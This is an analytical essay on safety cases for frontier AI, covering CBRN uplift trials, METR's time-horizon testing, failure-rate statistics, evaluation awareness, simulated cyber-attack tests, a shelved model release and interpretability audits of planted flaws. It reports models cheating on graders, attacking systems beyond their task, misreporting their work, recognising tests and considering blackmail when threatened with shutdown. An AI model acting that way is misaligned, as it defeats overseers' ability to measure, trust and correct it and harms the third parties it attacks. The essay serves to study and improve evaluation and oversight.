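For threats involving human attackers, the most direct evidence comes from uplift studies. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tried to make these studies easier to compare by fixing the criteria in advance. The team, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, recruited people with some scientific training but no expertise, and gave them scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that could cause at least 100 casualties. One group wrote a plan using only internet search and then revised it with a model, a second had only search, and a third had the model from the start. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

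This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Experts sometimes rated the model-assisted plans as highly as expert instruction, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. So good answers from a model don't prove uplift, because people might have found much of the same information elsewhere. The study is limited evidence of inability, though, because nobody carried out the plans and it left out more skilled people, whom the model might help more.

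The effects are much larger on computer-based biology tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours on the hardest tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants weren't getting the most out of them.

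### The biology trial

Laboratory work also takes manual skill, which tests on a computer don't measure. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use leading language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use. The models ran without safety classifiers.

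Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered its main outcome as completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. More people with language models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of significance.

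So few people completed the core tasks that the researchers pooled results from all five tasks, an analysis they hadn't planned beforehand. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They calculated an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. People with language models were also more likely to complete 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

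The trial doesn't prove uplift because the interval includes both no effect (a value of 1) and a modest negative effect. The main outcome was slightly worse with language models, and most of the evidence for improvement comes from secondary and unplanned analyses.

The trial doesn't rule out uplift either. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to complete the core tasks, so the trial was much too small for the rates they saw. If language models had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting it would need about 440 people in each group, by the usual approximation and assuming a one-sided test at the 5% level.

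The upper end of the interval matters most for an inability argument. A developer citing this trial could say that uplift on a typical task was probably below 2.62-fold for these participants and models. Whether that is safe depends on how many people might try to make a weapon, how likely they are to succeed without help, and how much extra risk is acceptable. None of these can be determined from the trial, which also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. The models are now more than a year old, and participants may not have used them well. For example, 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

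This trial and Zhang and colleagues' study both used models from around mid-2025, so their contrasting results suggest that computer-based tests overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory. If so, failing such a test is fairly strong evidence that a model can't help there. But models now pass many of these tests, so developers have to rely on laboratory trials, which are slow, expensive and much less precise.

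### When a test can no longer give a number

For models that might automate AI research, testers often measure the model working alone. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one case, Sol hid code in an intermediate submission to expose information about the tests used to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

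The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

No way of scoring attempts in which the model cheats is clearly right. Counting them as failures could understate the model's ability if it could also have solved the tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with tasks it may have been unable to do as intended, although finding a way around a test can itself be a dangerous skill. Discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

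According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting the successful cheating would place Sol far higher than the standard method does. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This may well be correct, but the inability argument is weaker than one based on METR's own test. By comparison, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an upper bound under six hours. According to METR, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about Sol that depended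 on confidential information, but METR didn't change its conclusions after OpenAI's review.

Longer tasks would let tests measure more capable models, but they wouldn't stop models from cheating. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Test designers therefore need tasks with fewer exploitable flaws, instructions that make the rules clear, and a scoring method they choose before seeing the results.

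### How much margin to leave

A model can become more capable after release as people find better prompts, tools and training methods. METR (2024) recommended a safety margin to cover improvements made by the developer before its next test and by outsiders, particularly if someone steals the model's parameters. METR also ran early experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate how much a modest amount of extra elicitation work could improve them.

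The margin needs to cover uncertainty in the test as well as later progress. An inability argument needs *U* × *g* < *T*, where *U* is the highest plausible value of the capability today, *g* is the factor by which it could grow before the next test, and *T* is the level at which it becomes dangerous. With METR's standard scoring, *U* for Sol would be 40 hours, so if the time horizon could double before the next test, the dangerous level would have to be above 80 hours. If METR discarded the cheating attempts, *U* would be 11,400 hours, and almost no threshold would be high enough to leave a margin.

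Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds to address several defeaters, including attackers with better data and improvements that nobody publishes, but the developer still has to estimate how large *g* might be. Redwood Research points out that no red team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, and proposes forecasting improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. This works only if the model stays on secure servers, where the developer can add restrictions or withdraw it. With open-weight models, the margin has to cover everything people might later do with them.

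### What a release decision would need

To base a release decision on a model's inability, a developer first needs a threshold for unacceptable capability or uplift. The tests need to be sensitive enough to rule out that level, and the results need to include an upper limit and the chance of missing a dangerous effect. The developer also needs evidence that its testers elicited at least as much as likely attackers could, and that their methods work on models that sandbag. The result needs an expiry date based on how quickly capabilities might improve. Current research meets some of these requirements, but none of the studies above meets all of them for a frontier model.

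For some harms, inability is no longer an open question. OpenAI no longer claims inability for cyber attacks, nor does Anthropic for existing chemical and biological weapons. Gupta and colleagues also found uplift for radiological attack planning with the model they tested. The question is still open for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automating AI research, though the evidence is weak for both.

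## Testing how a model will behave once deployed

Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer can no longer argue that it is unable to cause harm and has to argue that it won't. The main evidence comes from propensity tests, which put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and measure how often it does. Most trustworthiness arguments assume that a model that behaves well in these tests will also behave well in real use.

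More testing helps find failures too rare to have turned up yet, and the resources it takes are easy to calculate. But it does little about a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and testers run *n* independent tests drawn from the same kinds of use. The probability that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives, for small *p*,

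*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

A thousand tests without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 330. Supporting a bound of 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million tests without a failure, and a single failure among them would raise the bound to about 1 in 6.3 million.

At a billion uses a year, a failure rate of 1 in 10 million allows about 100 failures a year. That may be fine if a failure is a rude reply. If every failure caused a catastrophe, keeping the yearly probability of one below 1 in 10 million, the objective in Buhl and colleagues' example, would require a failure rate of about 1 in 10^16 per use. Showing that rate would take about 30 quadrillion tests without a failure. Most real failures are somewhere in between. To meet the same objective, a developer that had shown a rate of 1 in 10 million per use would still have to argue that no more than one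 failure in a billion leads to a catastrophe, and behaviour tests can't establish that fraction.

Meeting the formula's assumptions is harder than running 30 million tests. If the tests are 30,000 scenarios with a thousand rewordings each, and the wording hardly matters, the bound is closer to 1 in 10,000. The grading also has to be very accurate, and at this scale AI models would have to do most of it. A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the bound. One that wrongly flags 1 clean transcript in 1,000 would leave people with 30,000 false alarms to read.

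A failure rate also means little until the developer specifies which uses it covers. Between January and July 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, because a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have got online, and found six such runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A later search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to seven, or about 1 in 69 million. The two rates describe almost the same events but differ by a factor of about 3,000, and neither is the failure rate of a released model. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations as part of any safety plan. They could start with their choice of denominator.

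### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Since nobody can run 30 million realistic tests for every behaviour of concern, some researchers try to get more information out of each test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) builds on the fact that a model's answers vary, so a model that refuses a request once may comply on the five-hundredth try. Every query has an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Much of the deployment risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and Jones and colleagues found that these top probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

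They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the scores of the riskiest queries should follow a straight line:

ln(1/*n*) = *a* · *Q*(*n*) + *b*,

where *Q*(*n*) is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. They estimate *a* and *b* from the ten riskiest test queries and extend the line to larger *n*.

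For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces the behaviour with probability *p* = 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 with *p* = 1%. Then −ln *p* has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, the developer would expect the riskiest query in 10,000 to produce the behaviour 4.6% of the time and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13% of the time, although no query in its tests did so more than 1% of the time.

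To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries as the test set and forecast the risk from much larger sets, whose true risk they could also measure. They compared the forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a standard distribution to all the test queries. The table shows both methods' average errors as factors, converted from the logarithmic scale used in the paper.

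| Forecast | Average error | Average error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | About 50-fold | About 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability, from 1,000 test queries | About 6-fold | About 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | About 20-fold | About 320-fold |

A few large misses make the method look worse in the first row than it usually is. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, which matters because a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is.

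Jones and colleagues also forecast how many of 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model) would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. Their forecasts were off by about 11-fold on average. The questions were synthetic and multiple-choice, so a model's answers might not reflect what it would do in an open-ended task.

A safety case can tolerate errors of this size if the forecast is far below the limit. A forecast of 1 in 10 billion against a limit of 1 in 10 million leaves a thousandfold margin. If the margin were tenfold, the forecast would be of little use, particularly since the method doesn't yet produce uncertainty ranges. Also, the largest deployments in the experiments were only a thousand times larger than the test set. At the same ratio, a developer with a million test queries could extrapolate to a billion uses, but nobody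 has checked the method at that size.

The experiments assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past usage or a small beta test can provide a representative sample, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and users find new things to do with it. This kind of forecasting is therefore more useful for ordinary use that changes slowly than for attacks by a determined adversary.

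Testers can know that a rare failure will happen without knowing what it will look like. If a behaviour appears once in 10 million transcripts, they need about 10 million samples on average to see one example. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests more efficient ways to find transcripts that show the behaviour and that the model would plausibly have produced unprompted. It scores each method on efficiency, realism and how much of the behaviour's variety it captures. No training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline, in which researchers sample until they have some real examples and then fine-tune the model on them. The baseline doesn't solve the problem, because researchers must first find those real examples. The benchmark is also limited to behaviours that a simple text search can detect, such as profanity or switching language, and a text search can't detect deception.

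### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model that behaves well only in tests would pass any number of them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. So a developer can't assume that a measurement from early in training still holds at release.

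How much test recognition weakens the bound depends on the share of tests the model recognises. In the worst case, the model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, only *n*(1 − *a*) are informative, and the bound becomes 3/[*n*(1 − *a*)]. With 30 million clean tests and *a* at 20.6%, the bound would be about 1 in 8 million, not much worse than the 1 in 10 million without recognition. If *a* were 99%, the bound would weaken to 1 in 100,000, and if the model recognised every test, the tests would provide no bound.

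What matters, then, is whether *a* is close to 1, but the usual measurement can't show this. Testers mostly count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned evaluation in its reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even though Astra writes down less of its reasoning. The true rate at which Astra recognises tests may be higher still. Apollo had early access to Astra and saw low rates of misbehaviour, but concluded that they "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report allows for the possibility that its models recognise tests more consistently, and understand the gaps in monitoring better, than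 researchers believe.

A more direct approach is to show a model transcripts from tests and from real use, and ask it which are which. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) does this for current models and also measures how easy each safety test is to spot. The results depend heavily on how researchers set up the comparison. The choice of model that wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores and changed which models ranked as most aware of being tested. A prompt that worked well for drawing out one model's awareness could leave another scoring no better than chance. Because of this elicitation problem, a low score may mean only that the researchers used the wrong prompt.

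This makes it harder to interpret one of the more encouraging results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes software that simulates the work of an AI assistant inside a company. None of the models in the study could reliably distinguish the software's transcripts from real deployment data. If that holds under other prompts and for newer models, it would remove much of the worry about evaluation awareness in this kind of test. Souly still lists evaluation awareness among the study's limitations, along with the range of scenarios it covers.

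### Simulated temptations

AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests for such sabotage. Companies increasingly use their own models for safety research, so sabotage in that research could make later models less safe in ways that are hard to notice. Anthropic tests for a broader range of failures. Its researchers think of settings where a failure would plausibly do harm, write them up as simulated deployments, and run models through them with an open-source auditing tool.

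On 28 September 2026, UK AISI published a simulation in which a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out cyber attacks that nobody had asked for. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the earlier GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers that would normally block such activity, and no live systems were involved. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task explicitly to local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. The model often asked permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

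OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. Astra never went after the planted targets in the test modelled on the July Hugging Face incident, while Sol often did. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI also found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Even with no flags, 54,000 independent tasks could only show that the rate was below 1 in 18,000. Both sets of results may be accurate. OpenAI's training may have taught Astra to handle situations like the July incident without making it more careful in general, or the simulations may have differed in how real they seemed. Either way, a reviewer who had seen only one set would have wrongly predicted the other, which is strong evidence that propensity results don't yet transfer between settings.

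AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its result, since Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that the environment wasn't real. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. After the Claude break-ins, Anthropic built a simulation of the scenario and ran its models 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning described something about the situation as fake. A developer might take this as reassurance that the models would behave better in the real world.

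That would be a mistake, because Mythos 5 had reasoned the same way during the real incident. It repeatedly described its environment as a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and accepted the model's statements about its beliefs. It later replayed the transcript with added evidence that the internet was real, and the model carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence in isolation were much more likely to judge that it came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task. A safety case therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test that the model recognises, because a deployed model may mistake real use for a test.

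Anthropic's pre-release testing had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has since added such tests, and it calls building evaluations that are representative of deployed behaviour "an open research problem". In one of the new tests, none of Anthropic's production models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to exploit flawed tests did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that the test can detect at least one kind of bad model. Many propensity tests would be more convincing if they were also run on a model trained to misbehave.

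### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Test results may justify withholding a model even when the tests can't certify that a model is safe. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes giving an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

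The model had improved in another respect, since it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. If the same training makes a model both more persistent and more likely to exceed its scope, its behaviour can get worse as it becomes more useful, and a developer can't assume that a new version will behave as well as the last one did in tests. The safety case for each new version would therefore need new tests of behaviour.

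The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will act on bad results, at least when the model is an upgrade it can do without. It is weaker evidence that the models OpenAI does release are safe, because the tests may miss problems in those too. A few convincing failures are enough to stop a release, but a safety case would need to define a minimum standard for release and show that a model that barely meets it is unlikely to cause serious harm.

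Developers also have little time for this testing. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that it solved AISI's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, although AISI had expected the test to last months.

### Better measurements

On 13 November 2026 Anthropic published recommendations for designing safety evaluations. "A safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it," the company wrote, as quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Results can change with details such as whether a question is multiple-choice and the order of the answers.

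Many evaluations count how often a model refuses harmful requests, but a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well and still fail someone in crisis. Anthropic recommends that developers work with subject experts to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful compliance.

Developers can also test whole conversations. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a user who gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, so Anthropic has another AI model play the user and respond to the answers. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. If a model had a 1% chance of giving a bad reply at each turn, independently, it would fail about 18% of 20-turn conversations. Real users who escalate gradually could elicit bad replies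 more often.

Anthropic also warns that AI graders may overlook harmful information, for instance by passing an answer because it includes a warning. It recommends checking graders against human experts and reporting statistical uncertainty. This would make results more accurate and easier to compare, and developers could do most of it now. They would still need other evidence to predict how a model will behave in situations nobody has simulated.

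### What a science of generalisation would predict

Some researchers doubt that testing can ever show how a model will behave once deployed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, and can assess some misuse risks, but cannot robustly assess the risks from autonomous AI systems. It considers this limit fundamental to the current approach. If this is right, we would expect conflicting results like those on Astra. Jones and colleagues' results are some evidence against the strongest version of this view, because they show that at least some unseen failures are predictable when the kind of situation stays the same.

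A science of generalisation would have to use a model's test results and an account of its training to predict, with a margin of error, how often the model will show a particular behaviour in a deployment that the tests did not cover. It would also have to identify which features of a situation change that rate, such as an impossible task or doubt about whether the environment is real. Anthropic's replays are an early attempt at this, in which researchers changed one piece of evidence at a time and observed what the model did next.

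To test a science of predicting model behaviour, researchers would study the test results of a model about to enter use inside its developer's company, then publish forecasts of how often perhaps 20 behaviours will occur over the next 100 million tasks. Monitors would flag suspected cases, and people would check the flags along with a random sample of unflagged tasks to estimate how many cases the monitors missed. A behaviour with a true rate of 1 in a million should occur about 100 times, which is enough to measure the rate to within about 20%. A safety case could reasonably rely on the forecasting method if, over several models and companies, the forecasters' 95% ranges contained the true rate about 95% of the time and their forecasts were more accurate than simply assuming that each new model will behave like the last one.

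Researchers could start with a cheaper version that uses past models. The newsletter thezvi lists backtesting among the alignment measurements in OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases about training. For Astra, forecasters would receive only the results that OpenAI had before releasing the model and try to predict the rates that AISI later found. A method that predicted fewer attacks from Astra than from Sol would fail.

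Neither version would work for the rarest behaviours. A failure with a rate of 1 in a billion would probably not occur in 100 million tasks, so the experiment could not show whether a forecast was accurate or just lucky. The experiment would also miss a scheming model that behaves well until it has a rare opportunity to do serious damage. To rule this out, a developer would need evidence about why the model behaves well, which might have to come from the model's internal computations.

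## Reading a model's internals and its written reasoning

UK AISI acknowledges that its sabotage tests might miss a sophisticated model that acts only when it is confident of success. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares looking for deception by talking to a model with asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers can be informative, but they are unreliable.

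Many researchers therefore want evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. Interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour in terms of its internal computations, might provide it. A deceptive model can write whatever its developers want to read, but faking the computations behind the writing would probably be much harder.

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, is weaker evidence of the same kind. It shows more about why the model acted than the action does, but it is still the model's own output, and AISI counts it as external behaviour along with the final answer.

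### Detecting misalignment or removing it

AISI sketched three roles for interpretability in its 2024 statement on safety cases. In two of them, the developer uses interpretability only to detect misalignment, and has to show that the detector is accurate. It could have a red team build misaligned models and try to get them past the detector, or it could use other evidence, such as an experiment in which switching off the internal signal also stops the harmful behaviour. In the third, the developer uses interpretability to remove the misalignment.

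A claim that a flaw has been removed is harder to support. The developer has to show that it removed the whole flaw, and it can't use the same detector to check. If it keeps adjusting the model until the detector finds nothing, it may have removed the signal and left the flaw.

Roger Grosse worked out the detection role in more detail in a safety case sketch that Anthropic published. His hypothetical developer uses dictionary learning, which breaks a model's internal activity into "features" that each correspond roughly to a concept. A weaker AI model labels the features, and staff pick out the alarming ones, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. The developer then argues that the model couldn't sabotage the company's work without activating one of these features. Grosse didn't think any of his sketches fully dealt with sabotage.

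### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose a developer scans a model and finds nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the model was misaligned before the scan, *m* the miss rate (the chance that the scan passes a misaligned model), and *f* the chance that it wrongly flags an aligned one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is misaligned after a clean scan is

*pm* / [*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

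If *p* is 10% and *f* is 5%, a clean scan with a 30% miss rate lowers the probability that the model is misaligned to 3.4%. With a 1% miss rate, it falls to 0.12%. The starting estimate matters just as much. If *p* is 50%, a clean scan with a 30% miss rate still leaves a 24% probability of misalignment. Scanning alone would need a miss rate of about 1 in 1.2 million to lower the probability from 10% to 1 in 10 million.

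A safety case therefore needs a known miss rate, which the developer can only measure on models whose flaws it already knows about. In practice this means planting flaws in models and then searching for them. If a scan catches all *n* of the flawed models it examines, its miss rate has the same upper bound as the failure rate after *n* clean tests, which is exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95% confidence. The exact form matters when *n* is small. The hypothetical developer in Grosse's sketch validates its features on three models. Three catches out of three would only show that the miss rate is below 63%, and a bound of 1% would take about 300 models. The developer also checks that deactivating the features prevents the harmful behaviour. This is useful evidence that the features cause the behaviour, but it doesn't show how often a different flaw would use different features.

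The scan must also cover the whole model, since it will miss any flaw in a part it leaves out. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

Grosse suggests a way to argue for coverage without finding every feature. Researchers would measure how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor (a harmful behaviour that appears only in a specific context) and how often a feature must appear before dictionary learning finds it. If a backdoor took 1,000 examples and a feature had to appear 100 times, researchers would need to train the dictionary on at least a tenth of the training data. The argument assumes that accidental misalignment needs more examples than a deliberate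 backdoor. Grosse doubts that the numbers would be low enough to make this practical.

Alarming features are also hard to identify. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that current methods of labelling features need examples of them activating, but a feature such as harmful intent should almost never activate in ordinary use. The feature may also activate for innocent reasons, as in Grosse's example of a model writing about Voldemort.

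Finally, the scan has to stay accurate after further training. A developer that trained a model to avoid activating alarming features might only teach it to represent the same content in another form. Grosse's hypothetical developer therefore never uses the features in training, although he notes that this could be a serious drawback if such training proved useful. Ordinary training can also change how a model represents things, so the developer would have to revalidate the scan on each new version.

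### Audits of models with planted flaws

The main evidence on miss rates comes from audits in which one team plants a flaw and another looks for it. In an early exercise that Amodei describes, several teams found the flaw a red team had introduced, and some used interpretability tools productively. In 2025, researchers gave the same challenge to AI agents. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools uncovered the hidden goal. In one example, the agent suspected from the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

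These results show that audits can work, but testing a single model reveals almost nothing about how often they fail. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They then trained the models not to confess. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents admitted to it on about 51% of test prompts before this second stage, and on about 2% after the stronger version of it.

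An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make up to ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess captured the true behaviour. The agent succeeded in about 37% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in over 50% with the best tools. Those tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and returned all the answers, without reading the investigated model's internals.

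One of these tools made the target model write messages as if it were a user. This revealed that one model praised the work of Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. Because its training transcripts had involved Anthropic staff, the model wrote messages such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic". When the agent sent these messages back, the model's behaviour changed.

Interpretability tools had mixed results and helped mainly with models that were already easier to audit. The best tool, which answers questions about a model's internal activity in plain language, beat the default agent on 8 of 14 behaviours in one group of models. The largest gain was in detecting opposition to AI regulation, which the agent found in 88% of runs with the tool and in none without it. Reading internals is weaker than conversation on average, but it can reveal flaws that conversation does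 not.

If we treat 37% as a detection rate, the miss rate is 63%, and a clean audit would lower a 10% probability of misalignment only to about 6.9%. Even this is generous, since an agent with ten guesses isn't penalized for false alarms. More audits wouldn't necessarily help. If misses were independent, 16 runs at 37% each would all fail only about once in 1,600 times, but they weren't independent, because the default agent didn't find some behaviours in any of its runs.

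*AuditBench* is the best public attempt at the validation a safety case needs, and it shows why the result is hard to transfer to another model. How researchers planted a behaviour had a large and consistent effect on how easy it was to find. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were much easier to find than those learned from example conversations. Nobody knows which kind is closer to misalignment that arises by accident in training, or whether either resembles it, so the miss rate for a real flaw could be well above or below the measured one.

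Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal a behaviour when tested by itself but fail to improve the audit. Agents often used a good tool only five to ten times before going back to conversation, or followed false leads. A developer therefore can't cite a tool's accuracy in a safety case as the accuracy of the audit. The developer has to measure the whole process, including whoever interprets the results.

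### Reading words the model has not written

A different approach looks for what a model is disposed to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. At each layer of its computation, a model holds a long list of numbers for each word or word fragment. Call this list *h*, and the list at the last layer, from which the model chooses its next word, *h*_final. The lens measures how much a small change in *h* would change *h*_final, at that point in the text and at every later point, and averages this over 1,000 prompts:

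*J* = average of ∂*h*_final/∂*h*.

The researchers read a particular *h* by multiplying it by *J* and converting the result into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, in the same way the model does when it chooses a word. The highest-scoring words are those that this internal state generally makes the model more likely to write, whether or not it writes them in this case.

The researchers used the lens on a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test.

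They then deleted the internal directions for words such as "fake", "simulation" and "benchmark", and ran the test again. The model now mentioned a test in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). By the usual formula, the original result would have supported a claim that the blackmail rate was below about 1.7%, so for this model, passing the test depended partly on recognising it. In most of the new runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds. Deleting the directions may also have affected its judgement in other ways, so 7% isn't an estimate of how often the released model would attempt blackmail.

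This is a working version of an idea Grosse could only imagine, changing a model's internals so that the model behaves as if a test were real. It may be more useful for a safety case than a general scan, because it needs only a few directions and anyone can check its effect on the model's behaviour.

The researchers also tested the lens on two models with known flaws. One had learned to please the biased AI graders used in its training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. On ordinary prompts, including a sum, the lens's top 25 words consistently included "reward" and "bias". These words never appeared there for a model without the flaw, and an older tool didn't find them in the flawed model. The other model had learned to cheat on coding tasks and become more broadly misaligned. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of this model's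 answers to coding requests, even when there was no test to cheat on.

Catching two out of two shows only that the miss rate is below 78%. The researchers also knew what was wrong with each model and counted words they had chosen in advance, so unlike the audits, these trials weren't blind.

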